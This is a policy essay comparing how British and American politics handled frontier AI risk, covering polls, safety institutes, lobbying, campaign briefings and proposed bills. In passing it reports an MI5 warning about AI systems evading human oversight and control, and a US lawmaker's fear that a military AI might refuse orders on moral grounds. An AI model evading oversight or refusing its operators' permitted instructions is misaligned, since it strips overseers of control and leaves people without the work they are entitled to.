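| Attention | Low from the prime minister, growing in Parliament from late 2025 | Very high, with loss of control a theme of the prime minister's own |
| Institutions | Strong: AISI kept its work, its staff and its access to new models | Strong: AISI survived a reorganisation, and the prime minister created a Cabinet committee on AI |
| Law on frontier models | None | None in force, with a clause on testing proposed in October |

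The institutions deserve the best score, partly because they were funded. The Budget of November 2026 provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much will go to AISI, and computer security in hospitals would be worth paying for even without concern about superintelligence. Burnham will chair the new Cabinet committee himself, which gives it authority for now, but a later prime minister could abolish it without asking Parliament.

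The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the clearest legal development to watch. On 30 November Burnham promised to pass it with an amendment requiring a review of whether its rules should also cover government services. He has a majority in the Commons, so he can probably get the October clause through if he wants it. Ministers would then have to decide whether to use the power against a company that refused a test, knowing that the company might respond by keeping its next model out of Britain.

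## Britain compared with the United States and other countries

Labour kept the institute that a Conservative prime minister had founded, whereas Donald Trump revoked his Democratic predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. This contrast is the main evidence for the view that Britain took extreme risks seriously because its parties did not fight over them. But the two countries differ in other ways that might have produced the same result even if American politicians had agreed about these risks.

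### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

The fullest first-hand evidence on the British parties comes from ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described meetings she held as the group's policy adviser between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so she wrote to strangers and kept writing until they replied.

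She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but they mostly reacted alike. In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she attributed the differences between meetings mainly to lawmakers' personal backgrounds, such as whether they knew some computer science, had worked on related legislation or had a child in the technology industry. Answering a reader's question about the first account, she said she had seen no backlash against Sunak's focus on extinction or against AISI. This surprised her because opposition parties seldom praise what a government has done.

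These are a campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI. A lawmaker who thought the subject absurd could ignore her emails. ControlAI also has an interest in saying that members of any party can join its cause. García Martínez recognised part of the problem, which is that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that her idea is stupid, so she looked for public support instead.

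About one in three of the lawmakers in that first group signed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, although MPs and staff had warned her that nobody would. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. The 93 came from several parties, which is reasonable evidence that signing did not mark anyone as disloyal. But they made up only about 6% of the members of the two Houses, and it is unclear why the rest had not signed.

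Many politicians probably had no opinion, and they rarely have a party line on a subject they know little about. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

### What voters think

British voters also differed little by party. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports a YouGov survey from the month before the Bletchley summit, in which 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters called AI an important issue for public policy. More than 70% of each main party's voters wanted policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Majorities of both Leave voters (69%) and Remain voters (60%) supported a treaty banning AI that is smarter than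 humans.

Britain does have party hostility, though. In August 2025 researchers for King's College London's *UK's changing culture wars* asked people how much tension there was between supporters of different parties. The share who saw a great deal or a fair amount ranged from 63% of Conservatives to 78% of Greens. If AI escaped this hostility, the reason must have something to do with AI itself as well as with Britain.

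American voters are less divided on AI than the history of American policy would suggest.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2025) | 50% | 51% |
| Do not build advanced AI until people can control it (2026) | 83% | 84% |
| Require safety tests before release (2026) | 72% | 72% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (2026) | 53% | 77% |
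| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI well (2024) | 70% | 54% |
| The same question (2026) | 61% | 74% |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries (2026) | About 40% | About 60% |

The figures on concern come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Those on control and testing come from a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, found a larger gap between the parties on whether government had done too little, but a majority of Republicans still thought it had.

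Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend more on party in the United States than in Britain. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that Democrats became less confident in the government than Republicans after Trump replaced Joe Biden. Americans in both parties want someone to regulate AI, but many trust the regulator only when their own party appoints it. In Britain, a YouGov survey from December 2025, published in *UK Compass* by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 80% of adults did not trust the government to control AI, but 85% wanted stronger laws.

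A Fox News poll in May 2026 found that the American parties' voters also disagree about working with other countries. This matters for existential risk because a national ban on superintelligence achieves little if other countries keep developing it. Burnham could propose an international agreement without offending either side of the Brexit argument, whereas an American president who did so would please one party's voters more than the other's.

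### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. Sunak never imposed such a duty, and for nearly fifteen months the United States had a binding rule on frontier AI while Britain had none.

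A president can make such an order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to revoke it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Besides safety testing, the order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights, which gave Republicans more to object to.

The American AI Safety Institute, which Vice-President Kamala Harris announced on her visit to Britain for the summit, fared better than the order. Its director, a former White House adviser to Biden, left in February 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. Both bodies continued to test models. Marta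 Granados Hernández, in a 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the American government still ran evaluations through the renamed centre and had added a classified process in June.

The larger difference was in money. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed $10 million for the American institute in 2024 and 2025, and £100 million for the British one until 2030. Emran Mian had told MPs that the £100 million covered only the British institute's first two financial years. By his account, Britain had provided about twelve times as much over two years, although its economy was an eighth of the size. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told Granados Hernández that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. The American institute was already short of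 money under Biden, so Trump's election cannot explain its smaller initial budget.

Britain's cross-party agreement may also have depended partly on which party was in office when ChatGPT appeared. The Conservatives raised the alarm and created a small technical body with no power over business. They could hardly attack it later as left-wing regulation, and Labour had no reason to dislike a public institution. In America a Democratic president acted first, and his opponents could treat AI safety as part of his wider programme.

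### The same network in Washington

American policymakers had contact with researchers on existential risk too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of Oxford's FHI, gave $55 million to start a technology policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI and went on to run RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. Open Philanthropy also paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, much as CLTR had proposed for Whitehall.

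In early 2024 The Daily Beast published a hostile article about this network. It reported that RAND had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and had helped shape Biden's order. It also reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, opened a forum in December 2023 by talking about AI doom and asked his guests how likely they thought it was. The article wrongly suggests that the main worry is AI becoming conscious, but its account of the connections is more useful. It shows that the subject had reached the Senate's leadership within weeks of Bletchley.

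Paul Christiano worked for Sunak's taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, although some staff at its parent agency reportedly objected. Both governments therefore drew on the same expert, with the same past funders. The network's ideas and people cannot explain why the two countries later diverged, though they may explain why both set up similar institutes in the same month.

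Critics in both countries objected to the network's influence. In Britain they were mainly journalists and campaigners, and no governing party took up their criticism. In Washington some Democrats joined Republicans in asking for more transparency, and in November 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside FHI, should have registered as a foreign agent.

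A year later the attack came from inside the White House, where David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced the money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks.

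The donors did make these grants, but the grants do not show that the public's worries are artificial. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Still, an American official who spoke about extinction in 2025 risked sounding like the president's opponents, a risk that British officials did not face.

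### Covid-19 and party loyalty

On pandemics, the parties' voters differed far more in America than in Britain. In September 2021 Gallup found that 92% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. British official figures for the same month show that nearly 90% of people aged 16 and over had received a first dose. Take-up that high left little room for a 36-percentage-point gap like America's between Conservative and Labour voters.

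Much of the argument among British politicians about Covid-19 took place inside the Conservative Party. The Commons passed the emergency Coronavirus Act in March 2020 without a vote. In December 2021 almost 100 Conservative MPs rebelled against a requirement to show proof of vaccination or a negative test at large events, and Labour voted with the government to pass it.

Later pandemic planning fits the party explanation fairly well. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which Biden opened the next year. Trump's administration left it almost without staff in 2025, even though the law creating it remained in force. Labour, by contrast, kept the Conservatives' Biological Security Strategy. Agreement between the parties spared British officials from having to start again after an election, although the Covid-19 Inquiry showed that it had not made the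 country well prepared.

American Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about vaccines during the pandemic, but by 2025 they were almost equally worried about AI. A polarised country can therefore still agree about a particular technology, at least while its leaders send voters mixed signals.

### Congress and the White House in 2026

Republicans in Congress never united behind Sacks's position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee meeting in April 2026 where members of both parties discussed a wide range of fears. One Republican asked about fake pornographic images, and another feared that a military AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

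The break-in at Hugging Face that July gave them a common subject. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called the company's conduct "reckless" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the American campaign alongside his.

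By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
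- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models did. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals had become law, and one Republican's involvement was only a small beginning. But they went further than anything Burnham's ministers had offered, and they came from a more divided legislature.

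In June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary cooperation by AI developers, and on 29 September he signed voluntary commitments with leading companies. According to Reuters, six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump, who had scrapped Biden's rules, was now relying on promises from companies, much as Sunak had at Bletchley.

Some American states had gone beyond promises and passed laws. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December. Democrats controlled both state governments and could legislate without Republican help, and in California they were willing to use their majority. This counts against the party explanation, because the United States produced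 binding law on frontier AI despite worse party conflict, while Britain did not, even with broad agreement between its parties.

### Majorities, officials and companies

A British prime minister can usually act faster than an American president on uncontroversial subjects. In April 2023, Russell Wald and Daniel Zhang complained in Stanford HAI's *Conservative British Government Is Seizing the Day on AI* that Britain had found £900 million for a supercomputer and a national research facility while Congress had not yet funded a similar American plan. Relative to each country's economy, the British sum was more than three times what the American plan called for. Hardly anyone in either country opposed faster computers for universities. The American plan was delayed because a separate legislature had to provide the money.

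The same power lets a new British government quickly cancel its predecessor's projects. Labour shelved the supercomputer within weeks of taking office and revived it the following year. So a majority explains why Sunak could create AISI in months, but not why Starmer kept it.

Permanent officials help to explain that. A new American president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, roughly 1,300 of whom need the Senate's approval. Britain had 159 special advisers in March 2026, and a new prime minister also appoints about 100 ministers. Many of the American appointees run agencies and offices that permanent civil servants would run in Britain. Each change of president therefore removes people who know why a programme exists and brings in others who may have campaigned against it. In Britain, Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak in Downing Street, was running AISI for Labour by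 2026. This would have been harder if the parties had been fighting over AI, so the two explanations support each other.

America also has more companies to protect, since most of the leading developers are American. Their lobbyists and donors have a direct interest in who writes the rules. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by four technology companies in 2024, and reports that technology companies and investors planned to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 congressional elections. A British party could spend at most about £34 million on its national campaign for the 2024 general election. A British MP who calls for strict rules on OpenAI is unlikely to face a well-funded opponent for doing so.

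But the companies have ample access to ministers in London. Between October 2024 and December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The meetings alone do not prove influence, since ministers are supposed to talk to businesses, but they do show that the companies were talking to people who could pass a law, while ControlAI was winning support among people without that power.

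### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia share Britain's parliamentary system and permanent civil service, so they help to show what effect those features can have without Oxford University, Sunak or the Bletchley summit.

| | First official institute on AI safety | Funding announced | What happened to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £100 million | Labour promised them in 2024; Parliament has passed none for frontier models |
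| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million | A bill introduced in 2022 died in January 2025 |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | The government proposed them in 2024 and dropped the plan in December 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024 and 2025 | Biden's reporting duty lasted until January 2025; state laws followed |

Canada and Australia both created AI safety institutes, but only after Britain had. Araujo and colleagues note that people generally credit Britain with the model and that the early institutes in Britain, America and Japan had no regulatory powers. Australia joined the international network of institutes in 2024, a year before it announced its own. Parliamentary governments with permanent officials can evidently copy such an institute easily, but that system does not explain why Britain created one first, since Canada and Australia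 share it.

Canada's experience suggests that scientific expertise was not enough to make a government act early. Geoffrey Hinton had spent most of his career in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, yet the Canadian government moved later than the British. Besides scientific expertise, Britain had Google DeepMind's headquarters, researchers who had spent a decade on extreme risks, and a prime minister who wanted to hold a summit.

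Canada and Australia have each kept the same governing party since creating an institute, so neither case shows whether permanent officials would keep one going under hostile ministers. Parliamentary governments in both countries readily dropped plans for binding rules. Canada's Liberals lacked a majority when their bill died, but Australia's Labor government had one when it abandoned its proposals. Britain's failure to legislate looks much less unusual in comparison.

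ControlAI's experience in Canada suggests that cross-party interest is not unique to Britain either. One of its staff met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in roughly nine months, and in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings. MPs and senators from several parties later signed a statement calling for an international ban on superintelligence (AI Governance Tracker, *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*). Campaigners seem able to win supporters in more than one country by explaining the danger to lawmakers individually, even without the nearby universities that helped in Britain.

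The European Union did pass a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, although no party there has a majority. European politicians had begun work on the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to deal with more ordinary harms, and later extended it to general-purpose models. Britain had no such bill under way when the new models arrived, and its ministers had said they did not want one.

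### Whether the agreement would survive a costly law

The British parties may have agreed partly because most people had thought little about the subject. When one survey asked British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, about 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. In the *UK Compass* survey, 54% had no opinion of AISI, and parties gain little from fighting over an institution that most voters could not describe.

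That explanation fits 2023 better than late 2026. By then, after that year's attacks and break-ins, AI was no longer obscure, yet the September letter to Burnham still had signatories from the left of Labour and from the Conservatives. Official warnings may have helped to keep the subject out of party politics, because a politician of any party can repeat the words of MI5, the domestic security service, without seeming to take up an opponent's cause. When the Conservative Lord Fairfax questioned the Labour government in January 2026, he relied on a warning from the head of MI5, quoted by the House of Lords Library, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

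Voters of different parties agree less once a question mentions who should pay. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that between 55% and 58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of voters for Reform UK, a party of the populist right. Safety rules would also impose costs, so these voters would probably react to them in similar ways.

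Reform UK could make a bigger difference than the older parties. In December 2025, 23% of the *UK Compass* sample intended to vote for it. Among its supporters, 44% approved of Elon Musk, who runs an American AI company, compared with 3% of Greens. If voters came to see AI rules as an attack on Musk, Britain could quickly develop an American-style division. But 55% of Reform voters preferred reining in billionaires to supporting business, so regulation might also appeal to them.

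Climate policy, the nearest British precedent, shows that parties can agree on a law about a distant danger and still divide over it once voters notice the costs. During the campaign for a climate law, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008 with almost no opposition. Agreement lasted for more than a decade, while most of the costs lay in the future. Then about 50 Conservatives, by lgonza's count, joined a group opposed to the government's net zero policies, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

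In December 2026, a week after Burnham's warning about losing control, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026). California had passed an AI law alone, but most of the companies have their headquarters there and could not easily leave. One of them owns Google DeepMind, Britain's most important AI developer.
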